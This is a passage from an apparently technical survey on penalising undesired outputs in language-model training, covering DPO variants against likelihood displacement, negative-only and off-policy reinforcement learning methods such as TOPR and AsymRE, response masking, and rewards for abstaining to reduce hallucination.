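The other approach keeps the pairs and changes the loss. The five main repairs affect the Australian example quite differently. The table shows how much each loss changes from its starting value, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the settings shown. The losses have different scales, so the values are best compared within each row.

| Loss | Preferred reply raised | Preferred reply displaced |
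|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.139 | −0.139 |
| DPO plus supervised term, $\lambda = 1$ | −1.525 | +0.555 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | −0.139 | +0.024 |
| APO-zero | −0.075 | −0.074 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.75$ | −0.121 | −0.098 |
| Proximalized preference optimization, $\eta = 0.5$ | −0.127 | −0.088 |

Only the supervised term and DPO-Positive make the displaced result worse than no training at all.

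The supervised term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Its push on the preferred response does not depend on the gap, so it continues after DPO's own weight has shrunk. The main controlled evidence for it here comes from the refusal experiment, where it prevented the drop.

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It adds a penalty inside the DPO loss, but only while the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

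$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta(y_w))]\big).$$

Below that threshold, the loss pushes the preferred log-probability up $1 + \lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The preferred response can still become less likely, though. With $\lambda = 5$, if the preferred log-probability falls by 10, the rejected one must fall by an extra 60 to give the same loss, and a long rejected response can fall by more than that.

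*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compares both repairs on Llama-3-8B, trained on UltraFeedback. Its method, MixDPO, based on curriculum learning (ordering examples by difficulty), consistently outperformed both. This suggests that protecting the preferred response's probability is not all that matters with difficult pairs.

### Anchored preference optimization

Anchored preference optimization (APO) specifies which way each probability should move. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two versions. With $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta(y_l)$, their losses are

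$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's further. It is meant for data whose preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes.

The table of losses shows almost no difference between the two outcomes under APO-zero. At the start of training, APO-zero's gradient points in the same direction as DPO's, and the two diverge only after the log-ratios have moved a long way. Suppose the preferred log-ratio has fallen to −5 and the rejected one to −30, as can happen with long responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives a weight of 0.08 both to raising the preferred response's probability and to lowering the rejected one's. APO-zero gives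 a weight of 0.24 to raising the preferred response's probability and 0.05 to lowering the rejected one's, so its update now mainly restores the preferred response.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the losses on the datasets they used to test minimal revisions. The table gives the average change in score on the June version of MixEval-Hard, in percentage points. The average covers all 18 checkpoints because using only the best ones would overstate every method's performance.

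| Preferred response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision by GPT-4 Turbo | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Better of two answers from Llama | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| Better of two answers from other models | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |

The first and last rows support choosing the loss by the quality of the preferred responses. APO-zero worked best on the revisions, which were better than Llama's own answers. APO-down worked best when the preferred answers came from other models, about 80% of them from models weaker than Llama. The middle row is less clear, because APO-zero had the best single checkpoint but APO-down had the best average. These results all come from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

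On held-out pairs, DPO first moved the log-ratios much as APO-zero did, then pushed them down as APO-down did. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and decline in a model that handles images and text, and its remedy also holds the preferred response steady while training acts mostly on the rejected one. But the preferred response's scaled log-ratio under DPO was still about +2 at the end. If that ratio is measured in the usual way, the response remained more likely than before training. A fall from the peak therefore doesn't establish displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense, and a developer checking for it should compare the final value with the starting one.

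### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, introduced, weakens the penalty by multiplying the rejected log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w) - f\,\Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

The DPO-Shift paper proves that, after one training step, the preferred response's log-probability is higher with DPO-Shift than with DPO. The difference is $1 - f$ times a quantity that is positive when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions. With Llama-3-8B, this quantity was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. Some pairs contained extremely similar responses, including one in which both answers were "Female."

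DPO-Shift's drawback is a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and its measured benefits depend on the test. At $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the preferred test responses, which is lower when a model gives them more probability, was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. But on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of 10, the same setting scored 6.44 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and the two methods tied with Qwen 2-7B. Across both models, only 10 of 32 DPO-Shift runs beat DPO on MT-Bench. The best Llama run used $f = 0.9$ and scored 6.74.

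So making the preferred responses much more likely did not reliably produce better answers. Strengthening the penalty instead, with $f = 1.05$, soon made Llama-3-8B write unreadable text.

### Proximalized preference optimization

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO estimates one part of its loss. They show that the loss, averaged over all possible pairs, splits into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that holds the policy near the reference model. The second part needs no labels, so it could cover every response, but in practice DPO estimates it only from the labelled pairs. As a result, the second part constrains only the gap between the two responses in each pair.

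Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), restores the missing constraint by treating all unlabelled responses as one extra option, the hyper response. Its probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, so it costs almost nothing to compute. Let $r_H$ be $\beta$ times its log-ratio. For one pair, apart from a constant factor, their pairwise version works out as

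$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \sum_{r \in \{r_w,\, r_l\}} \big[-\log \sigma(r - r_H) - \log \sigma(r_H - r)\big],$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the constraint. Each bracket is smallest when the response has changed by the same factor as everything else. At the optimum, the preferred response's probability has therefore grown by a larger factor than that of the unlabelled responses, and the rejected response's by a smaller one.

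A particular long response usually has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has nearly all the probability both before and after training, and $r_H$ is close to zero. The extra term then pulls both log-ratios towards zero. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the preferred log-probability has risen by about 5.3 and the rejected one has fallen by the same amount. Gradient descent in a shared network may not reach that optimum.

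For their main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. Pairwise PRO scored 29.0% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 19.2% for DPO. PRO also scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with 20.2% against 18.4%, but DPO was slightly better on ARC, a set of science questions. With Pythia-6.9B, DPO's responses got much longer and worse during training, while PRO's stayed about the same in length and quality.

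Guo and colleagues also tested a version of PRO that needs only good or bad labels. They discarded 99% of the good responses from a dialogue dataset and kept all the bad ones, so penalties dominated the training. With the constraint weighted at 2.5, the trained model repeated meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Increasing the weight to 17.5 raised the win rate to 57.2%. When they discarded 99% of the bad responses instead, the model won 48.9% without the increased weight.

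### Do the repairs hold on recent models?

The comparisons of the five repairs above all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, released by mid-2024. Even *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, from February 2026, tested the supervised term and DPO-Positive on Llama-3-8B. These results don't show which repair works best on a current large model.

Newer proposals mostly support the diagnosis that DPO leaves the rest of the distribution unconstrained. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes displacement to a failure to account for unseen responses, and finds that it concentrates on a few outlier tokens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence from which DPO derives. It proves that a divergence can resist displacement only if the function defining it has its minimum at a probability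 ratio of at least 1. The KL divergence fails this condition because its function, $t \log t$, has its minimum at about 0.37. Meeting the condition may not be sufficient, and the paper's main evaluation covers one model and one dataset.

### Why keep the penalty at all?

Training only on preferred responses would avoid this displacement, but it would lose the benefit of contrasting them with rejected ones. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning methods on toy problems and full language models. Methods that penalised some responses, or that sampled new responses from the current policy, generally outperformed supervised training on a fixed dataset. Supervised training pushes the model to cover all the good responses, while the other methods can quickly move probability onto some of them.

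The advantage was largest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. When the model already gave them high probability, supervised training could work well and might need neither a penalty nor new samples.

In endpoint-probing experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, after supervised fine-tuning, and scored the positive and negative parts of DPO separately. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, while the negative part (the penalty) had no clear effect of this kind.

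For prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the positive part initially moved the model towards its final answers while the negative part moved it away. Later in training, the negative part moved the model towards those answers and the positive part held it back. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the negative part made a sustained contribution only late in training.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a part is harmful when it pulls the model away from its final answers. They removed the negative part early in training in one test and the positive part late in training in another, and both changes lowered the win rate. They conclude that each part is a useful regulariser while the other drives the model towards its final answers. They also suggest that the negative part, late in training, may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

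They then tried shifting the emphasis gradually:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^+_{\text{DPO}} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 between two chosen steps. The average win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than DPO's for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, over three seeds each. At its extremes this schedule removes one part completely, which is what hurt in the removal tests, so its benefit presumably depends on where the transition starts and ends. A developer worried about displacement should be cautious with it, because a late phase dominated by the penalty does little to protect the preferred response.

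### Choosing a loss for a set of pairs

Before training, the developer can narrow the choice with two checks. The first is to sample a few responses from the current model and compare them with the preferred ones, to see whether the preferred responses are better. The second is to rank the pairs by similarity, using the length-normalised CHES score, and read the highest-scoring pairs to see whether the two responses in each differ in any way that matters.

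| The two responses | Preferred response is better than the model's usual output | Preferred response is no better |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | DPO, while tracking the preferred response's probability | APO-down, or a better preferred response |
| Similar, with a real difference such as a corrected fact | APO-zero, or DPO with a supervised term | A better preferred response |
| Similar, with no difference that matters | Remove the pair | Remove the pair |

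The recommendation to use APO-zero for corrected facts is based mainly on results from minimal revisions, where, on average, APO-zero improved performance and DPO reduced it. DPO-Positive and PRO are reasonable alternatives. Unlike APO-down, these three methods are poor choices when the preferred response is worse than what the model already writes, because they would protect or reinforce the worse text.

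The top left cell has one exception. If the preferred responses are fresh answers from a much stronger model, the developer should leave out the rejected responses, because supervised fine-tuning on such answers outperformed every contrastive loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried.

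## Penalise failed attempts during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the undesired completions are the model's own failed attempts at tasks. The best-known evidence that penalties alone can work comes from this setting. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained language models only by penalising their wrong answers to mathematics problems, and the models became better at mathematics.

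### Training on wrong answers alone

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. In each round, it generated eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. A checker scored each solution +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. The negative-only version discarded the correct solutions and lowered the probability of the incorrect ones, while the positive-only version discarded the incorrect solutions and raised the probability of the correct ones. GRPO and PPO used both correct and incorrect solutions.

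The results use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 measures what the model can solve given many attempts, and it tends to fall when those attempts become too alike. AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
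| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, negative-only training raised accuracy by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO and PPO did, without reducing pass@256. Training on correct answers alone reduced pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem.

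Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers, but they trained it with this "thinking" mode off. Negative-only training raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% the original model reached with thinking on. Positive-only training brought no improvement. Penalising wrong answers was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

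### Why the penalties did not cause a collapse

Negative-only training on fresh samples has a substitute target hidden in its objective. Zhu and colleagues define the negative objective as the total probability of wrong answers, which training minimises, and the positive objective as the total probability of right answers, which training maximises. For any prompt,

$$\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1 - \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

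so the two objectives have exactly the same gradient. This is another case of the rule that a constant baseline does not change the expected on-policy gradient.

Real training only approximates that gradient, so the two versions can behave differently. Reinforcing one correct solution lowers the probability of every other solution, including correct ones that the model did not sample. Penalising one wrong solution raises the probability of the others in proportion to their current probability. Zhu and colleagues say this difference explains why negative-only training preserves diversity. They also made several updates per batch and limited the size of each change, so it is unclear how much sampling noise alone contributed.

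The same reasoning shows why the starting model has to be capable. Suppose again that each reply has its own logit, and let $C$ be the total probability of right answers. For a reply with probability $p$, penalising fresh failures lowers the logit by $\eta\, p\, C$ on average if the reply is wrong, and raises it by $\eta\, p\,(1-C)$ if the reply is right. If $C$ is zero, the penalties on different wrong answers cancel on average, and the updates are only noise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a pass@256 of 96.9% on the MATH test problems, so it could already produce a right answer to nearly all of them.

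Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when negative-only training continued for hundreds of gradient steps. It did not decline when they also reinforced correct answers at a tenth of the weight, so this version is the safer default. Their negative-only runs used no KL penalty but included a small entropy bonus. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong at reasoning, and with right-or-wrong rewards.

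In Wang and colleagues' endpoint probing, GRPO's negative part consistently pointed away from the model's final answers. The entropy results suggest this may be because the positive part concentrates probability on a few solutions while the negative part counteracts that concentration.

### What changes when the samples are old

Developers often reuse samples because generating them takes a lot of compute, or because some machines keep generating while others update the model. The samples then come from an older policy $\mu$, and penalising failures is no longer equivalent to reinforcing successes.

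Suppose the model answered the question about Australia's capital with "Sydney." 50% of the time, "Melbourne." 40% and "Canberra." 10% when the samples were collected, and has since moved to "Melbourne." The table shows the average change in each logit, with $\eta = 1$, when training penalises every wrong answer and ignores the right ones.

| Reply | Share of old samples | Current probability | Change from old samples | Change from fresh samples |
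|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.135 | +0.128 |
| "Melbourne." | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.320 | −0.120 |
| "Sydney." | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.455 | −0.008 |

Training on fresh samples makes "Melbourne." less likely, but training on old samples makes it more likely, even though it is still penalised. The many penalties on "Sydney." shift probability towards the most likely response, which is "Melbourne.", and this outweighs the direct penalty on it. If training continues on the same old samples, "Melbourne." eventually gets nearly all the probability.

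Reinforcing the successes as well does not fully solve the problem. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, applied unchanged to old samples with rewards of +1 and −1. It maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y) - \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The second sum rewards the model without limit for driving the probability of any past failure towards zero. When Llama 3 8B was trained this way on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs were degenerate and did not contain the phrase that introduces the final answer.

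### TOPR: taper the penalty

Le Roux and colleagues' method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), leaves successes at full weight and reduces the penalty on a failure as the model becomes less likely to produce it:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & R(y) \ge 0 \\ \min\!\big(1,\ \pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)\big) & R(y) < 0. \end{cases}$$

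Once the model is less likely to produce a failure than $\mu$ was, that failure's term in the objective is its current probability multiplied by its negative reward. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the objective is bounded. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any positive lower limit on the weight of failures would make the objective unbounded again.

In the example, "Melbourne." keeps its full weight because it has become more likely than in the old samples, while the weight of "Sydney." falls to 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. The penalties change the logits of "Canberra.", "Melbourne." and "Sydney." by +0.068, −0.040 and −0.028, so "Melbourne." now becomes less likely even before TOPR adds its push towards "Canberra."

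The taper resembles NPO's weight with $\beta = 1$ and likewise shrinks sooner on long responses. If every token in a 500-token attempt becomes 1% less likely, the ratio drops to about 0.007 and the penalty nearly disappears.

Successes keep their full weight so that the model can recover a correct answer whose probability has fallen along with that of wrong answers. Le Roux and colleagues compared this with tapering the weights of both successes and failures. Tapering both gave a slightly higher best accuracy but did much worse when successes were scarce, because the model could not recover such correct answers.

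On GSM8K, PPO soon stopped improving because most samples left the range in which it produces a gradient. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on successes alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

Removing the upper limit of 1 on the weights made little difference under the default settings. But when 60% of the samples were failures and Le Roux and colleagues loosened the cap on gradient size, training without the weight limit made the model worse. Bad reasoning rose from 12% of its outputs before training to 31% after. TOPR, which keeps the limit, still improved on the starting model.

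TOPR's accuracy also peaked when successes carried about 10–20% of the total weight and failures carried the rest. Le Roux and colleagues varied this balance by shifting the reward baseline. In a later experiment, they kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled uniformly. On MATH, the approach was less effective in the early rounds, when correct solutions were still rare.

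They found a similar benefit when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether solutions were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of judgements that their software could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%.

### AsymRE: lower the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep the simple update and change only the baseline $V$. Their method, AsymRE, maximises

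$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(R(y) - V)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

A lower $V$ puts more weight on successes and less on failures. With rewards of 0 and 1, training imitates the successes if $V$ is 0 and learns only from the failures if $V$ is 1. The choice of $V$ changes the policy that training converges to when the samples are old, but not when they are fresh.

Let $\bar R$ be the average reward of the old policy. If each reply has its own logit, the average change in the logit of reply $j$ is

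$$\eta\big[\mu_j (R_j - V) - (\bar R - V)\,\pi_j\big].$$

The first term is a constant push that depends only on the old samples, while the second depends on the current policy. When $V$ is below $\bar R$, the second term holds back replies that are already likely, so several good replies can coexist. When $V$ equals $\bar R$, this restraint disappears and the reply with the strongest constant push eventually takes over. When $V$ is above $\bar R$, the second term favours whatever is already likely, which is how "Melbourne." gained probability in the example.

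Arnal and colleagues prove that, with independent logits and $V$ below $\bar R$, training converges to a policy at least as good as the old one. They illustrate the transition with 100 options of different value. When $V$ was just below the average reward, the final policy still used many options, but when $V$ was at or above it, the policy settled on one, usually not the best. New samples from that policy couldn't help, because they no longer included any other option.

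Their experiments with language models used MATH and replaced the old policy with the current one every 250 steps. They set the baseline relative to the average reward of the eight samples for each prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy tended to improve as the baseline approached this average from below, then collapsed once the baseline reached or passed it. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, all seven runs with the baseline at the average collapsed. Runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1, a small shift given rewards of +1 and −1, were more stable.

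Lowering the baseline from $\bar R$ to $\bar R - \delta$ works because it adds a substitute target, the old policy's own responses. The advantage becomes $(R - \bar R) + \delta$, and the extra $\delta$ term pushes up the probability of every sampled response, right or wrong. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets AsymRE this way.

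Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) reach the same decomposition for a version with a KL penalty in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They show that the shift also makes training more cautious about responses that the old samples cover poorly. With the shift, the result is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any single policy that the samples cover well, whereas their guarantee without it requires samples that cover every policy the model could represent. The theory depends on the KL penalty, because without the penalty the average-reward baseline can push the model away from a policy that is already optimal.

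TOPR and AsymRE seem to require opposite weightings of successes and failures. A baseline at the average reward gives the two equal total weight. AsymRE needs successes to carry more than half of the weight, whereas TOPR did best when they carried only 10–20%. TOPR's taper can explain the difference, because it removes the penalty from failures the model no longer produces. AsymRE has no taper, so it has to keep penalties weaker overall.

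Le Roux and colleagues argue that lowering the baseline guarantees stability in general only when the baseline is so low that no reply is penalised. This is compatible with Arnal and colleagues' theorem, which concerns probabilities. As a wrong reply's probability approaches zero, its logit still falls by a constant amount per step if its reward is below $V$. This is harmless when logits are independent, but in a network with shared parameters it can cause the same drift as gradient ascent. Regularly replacing the old samples limits this drift.

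In an outside comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports mixed results for AsymRE. In one off-policy setting, AsymRE averaged 48.4% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2% to 70.2%), but lower on the three competition sets from AMC and AIME.

### Steps that correct and wrong attempts share

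GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, even though the attempt often contains many sound steps. This does no harm where all eight attempts begin with the same words, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and the pushes on those words cancel, as they do for the shared opening of a DPO pair.

The cancellation ends where the attempts diverge. Suppose that a correct and a wrong solution both calculate that 3 × 4 = 12, but in different sentences. GRPO reinforces this step in the correct solution and penalises it in the wrong one. The network represents the two contexts similarly, so the penalty can also make the step less likely in the correct solution. This is another case of likelihood displacement, here between attempts in the same group.

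Old samples can disturb the balance further. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss can be unbalanced even when the advantages sum to zero, because each advantage multiplies a log-probability under the current policy. If correct and wrong responses have very different log-probabilities, one side can dominate the loss and make training unstable. Dividing by the old policy's probabilities normally helps to prevent this, but some asynchronous systems don't have those probabilities.

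Selective token penalties are meant to spare the sound steps in a wrong response. Negative token hidden reward (NTHR) uses the network's hidden vectors, with the group's correct responses as a reference, to estimate which tokens in a wrong response would most lower the probability of the correct responses if penalised. It then weakens the penalty on those tokens. NTHR resembles the CHES score for preference pairs, but it adjusts the penalty on individual tokens instead of removing whole examples.

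A simpler rule protects tokens to which the model assigns very high probability, since these are often ordinary grammar or routine steps. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes one such method, C-RF + NTF. Zhu and colleagues note that the softmax already provides some of this protection, because the direct push on the logit of a token with probability 0.99 is only 0.01. But confident mistakes get the same protection, so a rule based on probability alone may spare the step that caused the failure.

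### Which drifted responses to leave out

Large training systems often use a cruder safeguard. They skip, or mask, a response when the current policy has drifted too far from the one that produced it. When training its open model DeepSeek-V3.2, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a mask only to responses with negative advantages. It averaged the change in log-probability over the tokens of a failed response and dropped the response once the model had become much less likely to write it. The reasoning is the same as TOPR's, but the penalty switches off at a threshold instead of fading gradually.

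PPO and GRPO use clipping, which ignores a token's gradient once the token's probability has changed too much. BAPO, another method from 2026, adjusts the clipping limits during training to balance the contributions of positive and negative advantages, which also slows the loss of entropy.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, question both how such masks measure drift and whether they should apply only to failures. Averaging signed changes can hide large movements. If one token becomes ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the average change in log-probability is zero. CARM averages the absolute changes instead. With a threshold of 1.02, it keeps a response only if its tokens' probabilities have changed, on average, by a factor of at most 1.02 in either direction.

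To isolate the effect of which responses are masked, Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with the same drift score and threshold, masking either all drifted responses or only those with negative advantages.

| Responses that the mask can remove | AIME 2024–2026 | LiveCodeBench-v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 75.63% | 50.58% |
| Negative advantages only | 60.28% | 42.22% |

Masking both kinds scored 15 points higher on mathematics and 8 points higher on programming. In the paper's main comparison, the same model scored 70.42% on AIME without the mask, so masking only the failures may have been worse than masking nothing. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 38.46% without the mask, slightly below its score with only failures masked.

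The group baseline may explain this. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the whole group, and CARM's mask removed about half of all responses in the main experiments. If the mask removes only failures at a similar rate, too few penalties remain to balance the successes, some of which are also out of date. The standard version of TOPR avoids part of this problem because it does not use a group baseline.

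The ablation tested a different mask from DeepSeek's, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's was a mistake. It used CARM's absolute score, which also removes failures that have become more likely, the ones that most need a penalty. DeepSeek's rule removes only failures that the model has already made less likely. Still, the result gives developers a reason to test masking both successes and failures before they assume that old successes are safe.

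### Failures that the model rarely samples

On-policy training penalises rare failures rarely, which protects the model but is a drawback when a rare failure would be serious. If the model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 attempts, training with batches of 8,192 attempts produces one about every twelve batches. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes RePULSe for such cases. This method keeps an ordinary reward objective for the main model and adds a second sampler to find low-reward outputs. An additional loss then lowers the main model's probability of producing those outputs.

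An early version applied REINFORCE to the second sampler's outputs and failed because it used their own average reward as the baseline. For example, if the sampler finds three bad outputs with rewards of −10, −9 and −8, the average is −9. The last output then gets an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely even though it is bad. The main model quickly learned to produce low-reward outputs, though not the worst ones.

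The remedy was a higher baseline, such as the main model's own average reward on the prompt. If that average is 2, the three advantages become −12, −11 and −10, and training makes all three outputs less likely. Raising the baseline from −9 to 2 subtracts 11 from every advantage, which adds gradient ascent on all the sampled outputs. AsymRE shifts the baseline the other way, which adds imitation. RePULSe relies on the ordinary reward objective to determine what the model writes instead.

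## Set the reward for "I don't know"

Penalising failed attempts improves a model only if it can sometimes produce a right answer. When it can't, its best response is usually to abstain. Fine-tuning can train the model to imitate a fixed "I don't know", but in reinforcement learning the developer sets a reward for each outcome, and the model learns from those rewards whether to answer or abstain.

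### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$ and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda.$$

This is positive when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The threshold is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.82 for $\lambda = 4.5$. The table applies both penalties to three questions.

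| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering, $\lambda = 1$ | Best choice | Average reward for answering, $\lambda = 4.5$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.80 | Answer | +0.45 | Answer |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | Answer | −1.20 | Abstain |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | Abstain | −3.40 | Abstain |

The penalty therefore sets how many right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. If right answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ respectively, the confidence threshold for answering is $(r_a - r_w)/(r_c - r_w)$.

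### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets $\lambda$, and therefore the threshold, to zero, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making confident false statements partly because training and evaluation both use such scoring. They propose penalising errors, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and telling the model what the penalty is.

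Under GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward never directly reinforces an abstention. If a group contains a right answer, its abstentions get a negative advantage. If it contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) reported the resulting loss of abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how training with a right-or-wrong reward changed abstention on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5% of them before training and on none afterwards. Its share of right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its share of wrong answers rose more, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

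### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so $\lambda = 1$. The average reward in a group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. So an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

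They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The table adds the answering threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
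| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions increased with the reward for them, as the formula predicts. TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers and still gave more right answers than the untrained model. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, so its abstentions were not random.

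Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the highest "truthfulness", which they define as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But this measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours models trained with that reward. If it counted an abstention as half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, and TruthRL, trained with 0, would score 49.2. A developer should base the abstention reward on how much wrong answers and abstentions harm the users.

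Without retrieved documents, the results depended more on the model. Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its right answers barely changed (40.1% to 38.7%). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers fell further, from 48.1% to 8.7%, but so did its right answers, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

### When a fixed reward ends in abstention on everything

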